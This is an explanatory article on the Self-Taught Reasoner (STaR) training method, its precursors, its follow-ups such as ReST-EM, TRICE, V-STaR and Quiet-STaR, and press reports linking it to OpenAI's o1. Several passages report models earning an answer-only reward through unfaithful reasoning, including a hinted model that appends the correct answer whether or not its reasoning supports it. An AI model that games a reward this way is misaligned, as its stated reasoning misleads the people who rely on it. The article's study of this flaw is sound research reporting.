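# Eric Zelikman's Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) and its influence on reasoning models

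## The 2022 method and the ideas it built on

The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) is a method for training a language model on reasoning that the model has written itself. The model works through a large set of questions in writing, trains on the attempts that reach the right answer, and repeats the cycle. Eric Zelikman developed it as a doctoral student at Stanford University, where he began in September 2021 with Nick Haber and Noah Goodman as his advisers. His co-authors were Goodman, Jesse Mu and Yuhuai Wu, who shared first authorship with him.

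Interest in STaR today has more to do with reasoning models than with its own results, which later systems surpassed long ago. Reasoning models are language models that learn, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. Like STaR, they learn from their own successful attempts. Whether they owe that to STaR depends partly on what particular laboratories did, and also on how much of STaR was new in 2022. A fair part of it had already appeared in earlier work.

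### Written reasoning before STaR

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text. They can then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. They can also steer it without further training by using a few-shot prompt, which places a handful of worked examples before the new question. The model tends to continue the pattern in those examples, though its parameters don't change.

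By early 2022 several groups had found that models often answer better when they first write out intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls these steps a rationale and describes drawbacks in the two existing ways to get models to produce them. Fine-tuning on rationales requires either thousands of examples written by hand or templates that work only when the general solution is already known. Few-shot prompting needs only a few examples, but models prompted this way generally did much worse than models trained on a large set of questions and answers without rationales. STaR aimed to turn about ten written rationales and many questions with known answers into a large set of rationales.

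### Expert iteration, from Hex to Lean

The loop comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions instead of by copying correct examples. In this field, a policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, and a value function estimates how much reward to expect from a given position.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration, a loop in which a slow process finds good solutions, a fast model learns to imitate them, and the improved model starts the next round. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The fast "apprentice" was a neural network, and the slow "expert" was a tree search that played out thousands of continuations before each move. The apprentice played against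 itself to produce positions, the expert searched each position for a better move, and a new apprentice learned to predict the expert's choices. The expert then used this apprentice to guide its next searches. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion, in 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move. DeepMind independently developed a version of the same idea in AlphaGo Zero, as Anthony and colleagues acknowledge.

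Mathematical proof suits the loop because a computer can check a formal proof just as it can score a finished game. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) applied expert iteration to Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. They had a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters search for proofs of a large set of statements, fine-tuned the base model on all the successful searches so far, and repeated the process with the new model. The share of held-out library theorems that the model proved in a single attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%, and by the ninth iteration the model had generated more than 90% of its training data. On artificial inequalities of graded difficulty, the model solved six problems at the hardest level without being given any proofs at that level. Running more searches without retraining solved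 none of them. Later Lean provers, such as *Goedel-Prover* (2025), have continued to use expert iteration.

Zelikman and colleagues name the 2017 method as an inspiration, and most of their changes follow from the move to ordinary language. No program can verify English reasoning step by step, so STaR checks only the final answer against the one in the dataset. This comparison takes the place of the expert, and it stays fixed as the model improves. STaR also has no tree search, value function, or verifier (a separate model that learns to judge whether a solution is correct).

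The STaR paper contrasts this simplicity with the Lean work, which it describes, not quite accurately, as depending on a separate value function model among other things. Polu and colleagues did use value estimates to guide their search, but the same language model produced them by predicting one extra token that represented the likely length of the remaining proof. They preferred this to a separate component because it kept the architecture simple.

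### The algorithm

STaR starts with a pretrained model, a dataset of questions with correct answers, and a few worked examples that include rationales. One round then runs as follows.

1. The worked examples go in front of each question in the dataset, and the model writes a rationale and an answer.
2. If the answer matches the dataset, the rationale goes into the training set. Nobody checks the rationale itself.
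3. For each question that the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. This step is rationalization. If the new attempt ends in the correct answer, it goes into the training set too, but without the hint.
4. The original pretrained model, not the latest one, trains on the whole set.
5. The resulting model starts the next round, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

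Steps 1 and 2 are a form of rejection sampling, which normally means drawing several answers from a model and discarding those that fail a check. STaR draws only one per question. Step 4 goes back to the original model to guard against overfitting. Polu and colleagues had already fine-tuned from the same base model each time, and the basic version of expert iteration for Hex had restarted its imitation learning from scratch.

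The paper illustrates rationalization with a question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The question is "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", and the options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. In the hinted version, the word "CORRECT" appears beside grocery cart. The rationale that follows is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense of the choices. This question is one of ten worked examples that show the model what a hinted question and a suitable reply look like. The model then produces the same kind of reply for the questions it failed. The hint is removed before these replies enter the training set, so the model trains on them as if it had produced them without help.

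Without this step, the loop tends to stall. A question the model cannot answer adds nothing to the training set, so the model gets no direct training on it, and progress ends when the model stops solving new questions. Given the answer, the model can work backwards to reasoning that supports it, which adds difficult questions to the training set that would otherwise be left out.

The term "rationalization" and the idea behind it come from Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They paid crowdworkers to explain the right answers to CommonsenseQA questions and trained a language model on the explanations in two ways. In "reasoning", the model wrote an explanation without seeing the answer, and a second model used the explanation to choose one. In "rationalization", the explaining model saw the answer first. Rajani and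 colleagues did not count rationalization as commonsense reasoning and regarded it as a way to make predictions easier to interpret. STaR trains a model on this kind of text as reasoning, and the resulting improvement is one of the STaR paper's more surprising findings.

### Why discarding wrong answers amounts to a reward

STaR filters text and fine-tunes a model on what remains, without computing a reward. Zelikman and colleagues show that it nonetheless approximates a policy gradient method, which changes a model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more probable.

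Write $x$ for a question, $y$ for its correct answer, and $r$ and $a$ for the rationale and the answer that the model writes. The rationale comes first and the answer builds on it, so the probability $\pi$ of a whole attempt is a product:

$$\pi(r, a \mid x) = \pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, r)$$

Now let the attempt earn a reward $R(a, y)$ of 1 if $a = y$ and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward: it depends only on the final answer, not on the steps. Over the whole dataset the expected reward is

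$$J = \sum_{(x, y)} \sum_{r, a} \pi(r, a \mid x)\, R(a, y)$$

which is simply the number of questions that the model can expect to get right. Training should move the parameters in the direction that increases $J$. The parameters affect the probability of each attempt but not its reward, and for any probability $p$ it holds that $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_{(x, y)} \sum_{r, a} \pi(r, a \mid x)\, R(a, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(r, a \mid x)$$

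Sampling attempts from the model accounts for the first factor, because each attempt appears with that probability. Each sampled attempt then contributes its reward times $\nabla \log \pi$.

If the model answers "fruit basket", the reward is 0 and the attempt adds nothing to the gradient, however sensible the rationale. If it answers "grocery cart", the reward is 1 and the attempt adds $\nabla \log \pi$ of the text it wrote, which is the direction ordinary fine-tuning on that text would take. Discarding the wrong attempts and fine-tuning on the rest therefore has the same form as a policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1.

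Zelikman and colleagues name two ways in which STaR only approximates the formula. First, the formula uses random samples from the model, but STaR uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. This makes the estimate less noisy, but the model may never try rationales that it considers slightly less likely. Second, STaR takes many gradient steps on one batch of attempts, as some established policy gradient algorithms do, although strictly the formula holds only for attempts by the model in its current state. Restarting from the original model departs further from the formula, since the attempts come from the latest model but the updates begin from the first one. Rationalization also departs from it, because the hinted model draws rationales from $\pi(r \mid x, y)$ instead of $\pi(r \mid x)$. Zelikman and colleagues suggest treating this as an off-policy estimate, one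 that learns from samples of a different distribution, but they left the connection to future work. To be faithful, such an estimate would have to reweight the samples, which STaR does not do.

Because STaR's reward is either 0 or 1, failed attempts add nothing to the gradient. In *Neural Symbolic Machines*, Liang, Berant and colleagues (2016) used a policy gradient of the same form to train a network to translate questions into short programs that look up answers in a database. However, they subtracted from each reward a baseline, the model's average reward on that question. This leaves the gradient unchanged on average, but it makes the estimate less noisy and lets training make a failed attempt less likely. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, also does this by comparing answers within a group.

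### Results with GPT-J

The experiments used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. It is small and weak by present standards, so the comparisons between training methods matter more than the scores themselves. The results on CommonsenseQA were as follows:

| Model and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot, answer only | 20.9% |
| GPT-J, few-shot with chain of thought | 36.6% |
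| LaMDA (137 billion parameters), few-shot with chain of thought | 55.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5% |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% |

The most informative comparison is between the scores of 60.0% and 68.8%. Both models started from GPT-J, but the STaR model trained on only 69.7% of the questions, because the rest had failed the filter, while the other trained on all of them. The STaR model's advantage therefore came from the rationales. The near tie with GPT-3 deserves a little more caution. The scores come from the development set of 1,221 questions, where half a percentage point is about six questions, and Zelikman and his colleagues ran STaR until its performance levelled off and reported its best result.

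GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculation steps, was much harder. GPT-J solved 5.8% of the problems after fine-tuning on answers alone, 10.1% with STaR, and 10.7% with rationalization added. Rationalization supplied only 0.5% of the training data, perhaps because knowing the final number does little to help a model find the steps that lead to it.

On the addition of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any written working. Without rationalization, STaR learned shorter sums before longer ones and made little progress on three-digit sums until it could do two-digit ones. Rationalization let it improve on several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32% in a single round.

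Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one, and 74% more likely to prefer it to a human explanation from Rajani and colleagues' collection. The researchers took the second result as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from crowdworkers, not as evidence of human-level reasoning. In a later release of that collection, one explanation about rivers and valleys appears word for word more than 400 times.

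### What the filter lets through

STaR in this form amplifies an ability the model already has from pretraining, so the model must solve some problems correctly at the start. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start the loop even on addition, because it produced too few correct attempts to learn from.

A deeper problem is that correct answers can come from bad reasoning. With five options, a model will be right about 20% of the time by guessing, and the rationale for every lucky guess enters the training set. One question in the paper's appendix mentions a squirrel that has run up to its home and asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The model correctly answered "tree", but its reasoning was that squirrels are not small dogs. Another question asks where Billy, who bought coffee, might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. A model that had seen hints during training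 argued that people wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", the option the hint had marked. The problem would be worse with only two options, and the paper leaves open how to filter out bad reasoning in such cases. Liang and colleagues had met the same problem in 2016: a program that looks up a person's place of birth gives the right place of death whenever the two coincide.

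As an alternative to rationalization, Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more correct answers for training by having the model attempt each question several times at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next token. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, the resulting models were consistently worse than STaR without rationalization. The extra attempts produced more right answers, but too often through wrong reasoning, and on addition the written working gradually became meaningless. Ten samples per question also took about ten times as much computation as one. The model had 6 billion parameters and its extra attempts were often poor, so the finding does not settle whether repeated sampling would hurt a stronger model.

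### The claims to be first

The STaR paper describes its method as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to let a pretrained large language model repeatedly use its language modelling ability to improve itself. On his homepage, Zelikman makes a narrower claim, that STaR was the first paper to train language models on their own rationales to reason in natural language.

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) is evidence against the broad claim. It describes GPT-f, a pretrained language model that wrote proofs in Metamath, another formal language. Polu and Sutskever added the proofs it found to its training data, retrained it and let it search again, and they proposed this as a strategy for continuous self-improvement. A value estimate guided the search in most runs, but one set of experiments left it out and only added new proofs. Over two rounds,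 the smaller model, with 160 million parameters, rose from 34.79% to 38.34% of held-out theorems, and the larger one from 42.56% to 43.15%. The gains were small, but they came from a pretrained language model training on its own verified output, about two years before STaR. The claim could hold only if "large" excludes these models, since GPT-J had about eight times as many parameters as the bigger one, or if formal proofs do not count as language.

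The cycle of filtering and training is older still. Before turning to policy gradients, Liang and colleagues had their network search for programs that gave the right answer, trained it on the best one found for each question, left out the questions it could not solve, and repeated. This procedure is very close to STaR without rationalization, except that the network had no pretraining as a language model and wrote code instead of prose. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the NeurIPS version of *STaR* acknowledging that alternating between filtering and training had a basis in earlier language-processing research, but they kept the claim to be first.

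The strongest challenge to the narrower claim is *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2020). They classified sentences, for example by whether a restaurant review is favourable, using between 70 and 203 human explanations per dataset. A pretrained model wrote an explanation for each sentence with the correct label in view, much as in rationalization, and a second model learned to predict the label from the sentence and the explanation. They alternated between training the two models, and in one variant they also trained the first model on explanations it had written itself. So by 2020 a model had already learned from its own natural-language explanations, with only a few human examples.

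The earlier methods lacked a model that reasons its way to an answer it does not yet have. Zhou and colleagues found that explanations written without the label were often irrelevant or misleading, so at test time they retrieved existing explanations of similar sentences instead. STaR trains a single model to write the rationale first, without the label, and then take its answer from that rationale. Zelikman's narrower claim still holds given this earlier work.

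## Follow-up methods, 2023 to 2024

STaR made one attempt at each question, discarded failed attempts, and needed a dataset that supplied the answers. In 2023 and early 2024, researchers relaxed each of these restrictions, and a few compared STaR's training loop with more elaborate reinforcement learning. Some built directly on STaR, while others arrived at nearly the same loop from statistics or other work on self-training, so a method that resembles STaR may not be based on it.

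### Many attempts per question

Repeated sampling had made STaR worse in 2022, when GPT-J too often reached the right answer through bad reasoning, but stronger models benefited from it. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, called their version rejection sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then had each model write 100 solutions to every training question. They removed solutions with a wrong answer or with arithmetic that failed a check in Python, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the remaining solutions and the human-written ones together. The procedure has one round and no rationalization.

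Yuan and colleagues' use of rejection sampling raised accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion one. The 33-billion model did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). About 89% of its attempts at the training questions were correct, but the correct solutions contained fewer than three distinct sequences of calculations per question, compared with more than five for the smaller models. The variety of solutions mattered more than their number. Keeping duplicates made little difference to accuracy, while pooling solutions from several models raised the 7-billion model to 49.3%. Yuan and colleagues cite STaR among earlier uses of rejection sampling but describe their own procedure as a simplified version of a 2023 method by Zhu and others.

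*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) applied the loop to larger models and harder problems at Google DeepMind. Its method, ReST-EM, is named after Reinforced Self-Training, an earlier method, and expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model when some of the data is missing. Here the missing data is a good solution $s$ to each question $x$. The method alternates between two steps.

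In the Generate step, the current model $\pi_t$ writes many solutions and a reward $R$ of 0 or 1 marks each as wrong or right. The aim is to sample from the distribution

$$q(s \mid x) \propto R(x, s)\,\pi_t(s \mid x)$$

which is just the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions taken out. Sampling and filtering does exactly that. In the Improve step, the original pretrained model trains to make solutions from $q$ as probable as possible, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the survivors. If both steps were exact, each round would raise, or at least not lower, a lower bound on the log-probability of success. Unlike standard reinforcement learning, the method draws all its samples from a fixed model before any training starts, which makes it cheaper to run on large models.

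Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM with Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the introductory part of APPS, a set of programming tasks whose solutions a computer can test. The models wrote 32 solutions per MATH problem and 64 per APPS problem. The researchers trained on at most 10 correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.94 percentage points for the small model and 6.34 for the large one. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points.

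Most of the improvement came in the first round. The large model reached 41% on MATH in the second round and 41.9% in the third, while results on APPS got worse in the second round. The likely cause is overfitting, because accuracy on the training problems kept rising. APPS has only about a third as many training problems as MATH. Repeating the loop still helped somewhat on MATH, where a single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%.

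A smaller experiment gives firmer support to STaR's central idea. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once. They trained one copy of the model on a single human solution to each question and another on a single solution by the model. The copy trained on the model's solutions did better. They tentatively suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write anyway.

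The larger gains for larger models seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues' findings, but the difference is probably due to the problems used. A model has little left to discover when it already solves nearly all its training questions, as the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA did on GSM8K. Competition problems still leave even a large model much to discover.

Singh and colleagues arrived at this loop in ReST-EM by building on Reinforced Self-Training and a 1997 paper by Dayan and Hinton on expectation-maximization for reinforcement learning. They describe STaR as a closely related method that differs mainly in its use of greedy decoding and rationalization. In their preliminary experiments, rationalization produced many more right answers with wrong reasoning. Several extensions of STaR also omit rationalization and draw multiple samples, according to *AdaSTaR* (2025), which proposes a later variant.

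### Giving hard questions more weight

More samples make it likelier that a hard question contributes something to training, but the loop still favours easy ones. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, traced this bias to the quantity that STaR tries to maximize. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the model answers question $x$ correctly, summed over all the rationales it might write. STaR's expected reward is the sum of these probabilities, and the gradient for one question is

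$$\nabla P(x) = P(x)\,\nabla \log P(x)$$

The factor $P(x)$ in front means that a question the model solves 1% of the time gets one ninetieth of the weight of a question it solves 90% of the time. The model can in effect give up on the hard ones. Phan and colleagues maximize the sum of $\log P(x)$ instead, which removes the factor. The gradient then becomes an average over the rationales that lead to the right answer:

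$$\nabla \log P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi(r \mid x, y)}\big[\nabla \log \pi(r \mid x)\big]$$

Models rarely sample correct rationales for hard questions. TRICE therefore keeps one rationale per question in a memory, initially filled by a model with access to the answers. At each training step, the model writes a new rationale without access to the answer, and this replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. The model then trains on the stored rationale, provided that it is correct, so a question does not drop out of training because the latest attempt failed.

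TRICE also learns from failed attempts. It subtracts from the gradient a correction scaled by the model's average success rate. If that rate is 90%, a new correct rationale gets only a tenth of its usual weight, since the model has little to learn from it. When the new rationale is wrong, the model trains on the stored correct one at full weight, and the correction lowers the probability of the wrong one with a weight of 0.9. Early in training, when most attempts fail, the correction is small because a typical failure then carries little information. Like the baseline that Liang and colleagues used in 2016, the correction reduces noise without changing the average gradient.

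Reweighting the hinted rationales, the correction that STaR omitted, seems a more direct remedy, but Goodman (2024) recalled in the talk *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling* that the STaR team had tried it with several samples per question and found no benefit. The weights were so extreme that the procedure amounted to picking the single best rationale. A related scheme tried by Phan and colleagues favoured short rationales until the model wrote none at all. When they tuned it to avoid that, the hinted model reasoned as it would have without the hint and then added the correct answer at the end, whether or not it followed from the reasoning.

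The TRICE experiments used a medium-sized PaLM 2 model on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks. Training adjusted only a short sequence of vectors placed before each question and left the model's own parameters unchanged. The scores below are for versions that started from rationales the model had generated.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
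| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE without the correction | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE with the correction | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE clearly beat STaR on both. On BIG-Bench Hard, STaR also scored below training on answers alone, which reached 70.4%, whereas STaR had won that comparison on CommonsenseQA in the original paper. Each BIG-Bench Hard task had only about 150 training questions, and STaR had nearly memorized one set of rationales for them, so each new round would mostly reproduce the last. On GSM8K, however, rejection sampling scored about three points higher than TRICE, which doesn't fit the conclusion that TRICE outperforms it too. The evidence for TRICE's more careful mathematics is therefore good against the original STaR but mixed against a version that just samples more. Phan and colleagues name STaR first among the methods that inspired TRICE.

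### Turning wrong answers into a verifier

In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) train a verifier on both correct and incorrect solutions. They keep STaR's loop for the generator, the model that writes the solutions. They present V-STaR as an extension of STaR and trace the whole family of self-improvement methods back to STaR and two methods from 2023.

The generator starts with fine-tuning on human solutions and then writes 16 solutions per problem in each of three rounds. The correct ones join its training data, and all of them go to the verifier, which learns by direct preference optimization (DPO). Other researchers had developed DPO to train models on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Here the correct solution plays the part of the preferred response. A problem with ten correct solutions and six wrong ones can supply up to 60 pairs. For a correct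 solution $s^+$ and an incorrect one $s^-$, the verifier $V$ minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(h(x, s^+) - h(x, s^-)\big), \qquad h(x, s) = \beta \log \frac{V(s \mid x)}{G(s \mid x)}$$

where $G$ is the model after its first fine-tuning, which stays fixed, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely $V$ stays to $G$. The loss falls when the verifier makes the correct solution more probable, and the incorrect one less probable, than $G$ does. The verifier is thus itself a language model, and its score for a solution is the probability it assigns to that text. At test time the generator writes many candidates, the verifier scores them, and the one with the highest score becomes the answer.

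Hosseini and colleagues used LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained the models on GSM8K for mathematics and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, for code. They also tested them on 150 of the easiest MATH problems and on HumanEval, another programming test. When picking the best of 64 candidate solutions, V-STaR scored 6 to 17 percentage points higher in mathematics and 4 to 12 higher in code than two baselines: a version of STaR with 16 samples per problem, and a verifier trained on solutions from a generator that had not gone through the loop.

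V-STaR's gains over STaR came from an uneven comparison, because the STaR baseline gave one answer per problem while V-STaR chose among 64. A fairer test on GSM8K gave both methods the same number of candidates and took the STaR model's most common answer. V-STaR still scored higher, though its lead began to shrink beyond 64 candidates. It also beat a version that trained the verifier on the same number of samples in a single round, so repeating the loop helped. On MBPP, later rounds improved the verifier more than the generator, and a fourth round added only 0.3 points. Using the verifier to select which correct solutions the generator should train on also brought no substantial gain on MBPP. The wrong answers helped V-STaR choose among solutions, but its generator trained only on correct ones, as in STaR.

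Later work included errors in the generator's training data. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) combined selected wrong attempts, a prompt to reflect, and a correct solution into single training examples. This outperformed rejection sampling fine-tuning on several mathematics tests, most clearly on hard problems.

### Thoughts about ordinary text

All these methods need problems with answers that a program can check. In March 2024, Zelikman, Harik, Haber, Goodman and others proposed *Quiet-STaR*, which avoids this requirement. They observe that most writing leaves some reasoning unstated, such as the steps between the lines of a proof, so a model could learn to reason by working out what helps it predict the text that follows. They call the method a generalization of STaR, with the text that follows replacing the correct answer as the test of the model's reasoning.

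In the first of Quiet-STaR's three parts, the model generates a short hidden thought after every token of a passage, using special learned tokens to mark where each thought starts and ends. To make this feasible, the model extends the thoughts at all positions in parallel, and each thought can draw only on itself and the text before it.

Second, a small network called the mixing head combines two predictions of the next token, one made with the thought and one without. The head takes the model's internal state before and after the thought as input and outputs a weight for the prediction made with the thought. An untrained model's thoughts are mostly a distraction, so the head lets the model rely on the prediction made without them until they become useful.

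Third, the model generates several thoughts at each position and compares them. The reward for a thought $T$ is

$$R(T) = \log p(\text{next tokens} \mid T) - \log \bar{p}(\text{next tokens})$$

where $p$ is the mixed prediction and $\bar{p}$ is its average over all the thoughts at that position. A policy gradient then makes the better-than-average thoughts more probable. The reward covers several following tokens, since a thought may help with the meaning of a passage without settling the very next word. In principle the worse thoughts should become less probable, but Zelikman and colleagues left out negative rewards because training was more stable without them. So in practice Quiet-STaR, like STaR, reinforces successes and ignores failures.

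In one example, a web page says that magnesium nitride can be "formed by heating the metal". Before the word "formed", the model generated a thought about the reaction of magnesium with nitrogen, which made the mention of heating easier to predict. Thoughts did little for the average token, and most of the benefit came from difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

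The experiments used Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages. The model then answered test questions without examples, written working or any training on the tests. Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Training on more general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Longer thoughts worked better, although performance in several runs declined as training went on.

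These scores are low compared with what the same model could do when it wrote out its reasoning. When it generated eight written chains of thought and took the most common answer, it solved 40.6% of a sample of GSM8K problems before Quiet-STaR and 47.7% after. The sample had only 128 problems, so the difference is about nine problems. Quiet-STaR is notable because training on ordinary text improved the model's reasoning on tests it had never trained for, but it did not show that hidden thoughts could replace a written chain of thought.

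The improvement required much more computation. With thoughts of 16 tokens, the model generates at least 16 hidden tokens for every visible one, even where the next token is obvious, because this version has no way to generate thoughts selectively. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) is designed to keep the benefit with less computation. It trains the model in stages, from easier to harder ways of reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning to return it to ordinary next-token prediction without thought tokens.

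### Expert iteration against online reinforcement learning

Most of these methods, like STaR, collect a batch of solutions, filter it and train on what remains. Online algorithms instead keep sampling from the latest version of the model as they update it. The best known at the time was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update and uses a value function to judge whether an attempt did better than expected. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Havrilla, Du and colleagues compared PPO with expert iteration, using Llama 2 models on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. They trace expert iteration to the 2017 work on Hex and cite STaR as one application of it to language models. Their version drew 96 solutions per question, kept the distinct correct ones and retrained from the original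 model. Like the STaR team, they found this restart crucial.

The table gives accuracy with a single answer per question and a reward only for the final answer.

| Test and starting point | Model size | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after training on human solutions | 7 billion | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| GSM8K, after training on human solutions | 13 billion | 48% | 53% | 51% |
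| GSM8K, pretrained model only | 7 billion | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| GSM8K, pretrained model only | 13 billion | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, pretrained model only | 7 billion | 6% | 58% | 44% |
| SVAMP, pretrained model only | 13 billion | 5% | 69% | 51% |

Expert iteration, the simpler method, performed better than PPO in most cases, and where PPO did better, it was by a single point. Rewarding intermediate steps did not change this. With models already trained on human solutions, expert iteration used roughly ten times as many samples as PPO, but both took about a day.

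Havrilla and colleagues attributed the similar results to a lack of exploration. With 96 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 80% of GSM8K at least once after expert iteration and 77% after PPO, but brief training on human solutions had already brought it to 76%. Both algorithms mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. If neither finds new kinds of solution, the more sophisticated algorithm has little extra to learn from. They considered better exploration fundamental to further progress. Their experiments covered only grade-school problems and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

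Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, a study from Goodman's group. They trained a small model from scratch on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, for example, the player can take 74 − 44 = 30, then 36 − 24 = 12, then 30 − 12 = 18. One version of the model learned from perfect solutions like this and solved 26% of new problems. Another learned from written records of whole searches, including dead ends and backtracking, and solved 51%, even though only 57% of the searches it learned from had reached the target.

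Gandhi and colleagues then tried to improve the searching model further. They applied STaR by name, as a form of expert iteration, and compared it with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), an online algorithm with a separate value network. STaR stopped improving after three rounds with a gain of about 5 percentage points, and APA gained about 6. The improved models also went somewhat beyond the search programs they had learned from, solving roughly 36% of a set of training problems that the original programs had failed on and about 4% of those that none of the programs could solve. Goodman said the two algorithms gave about the same results and that both plateaued. He offered as speculation that models explore too little by themselves and that further progress would need more aggressive exploration during training.

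### True-or-false questions

STaR's filter can accept bad reasoning, and better exploration would not fix that. The STaR paper expected this problem to be worse on tasks with only two possible answers. According to Goodman, plain STaR did collapse on true-or-false logic tasks, and the loop worked only after a logic tool constrained the reasoning.

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), by Poesia, Gandhi, Zelikman and Goodman, combined STaR with a tool that checks a model's deductions as it writes them. The model writes ordinary text until it opens a special kind of bracket, where a logic program restricts it to statements that are valid at that point. For example, if the model has recorded that every dumpus is an impus and that Wren is a dumpus, it may infer that Wren is an impus. The words are invented so that general knowledge is no help. The tool restores some of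 the step-by-step checking that expert iteration had in formal mathematics. In each round of training, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters attempted 200 problems that took one to five steps of deduction, and the researchers compared three criteria for choosing which of its correct answers to train on.

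## Q*, Strawberry and o1: the evidence for a link

While academic groups were extending STaR, OpenAI was secretly working on the project that became its reasoning model o1. One press report compared this project to STaR, and many readers have since treated STaR as its origin. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained o1, so the case for a link depends heavily on a few remarks from people, some of whom knew much more about the work than others.

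### From Q* to o1

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. On 22 November The Information reported that senior OpenAI researchers had built a model called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), published the same day, cited two unnamed people who said that staff had written to the board about a discovery that might threaten humanity. One source said that Q* needed vast computing resources and did mathematics only at the level of grade-school students, but that its results had made researchers very optimistic.

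Reuters could not verify these abilities and had not seen the letter. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) cited a source of The Verge who said the board never received such a letter. Reuters did not explain how Q* worked. The Information gave one technical clue, repeated by The Decoder, that test-time compute (the computation a system uses to find an answer after training) was important.

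Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* made the name Strawberry public in July 2024. Reuters identified it as the former Q* and described a special form of post-training (training done after pretraining), intended to produce a model that could plan ahead and do research on the internet by itself. The Information, citing two people who had been involved, also reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q*. OpenAI released the model as o1 on 12 September 2024, as Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg.

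OpenAI at first released only a preview of o1, o1-preview, and a smaller version, o1-mini. Three weeks later, in the talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo (2024) gave scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored about 13%, o1-preview about 56%, and the full o1 83%.

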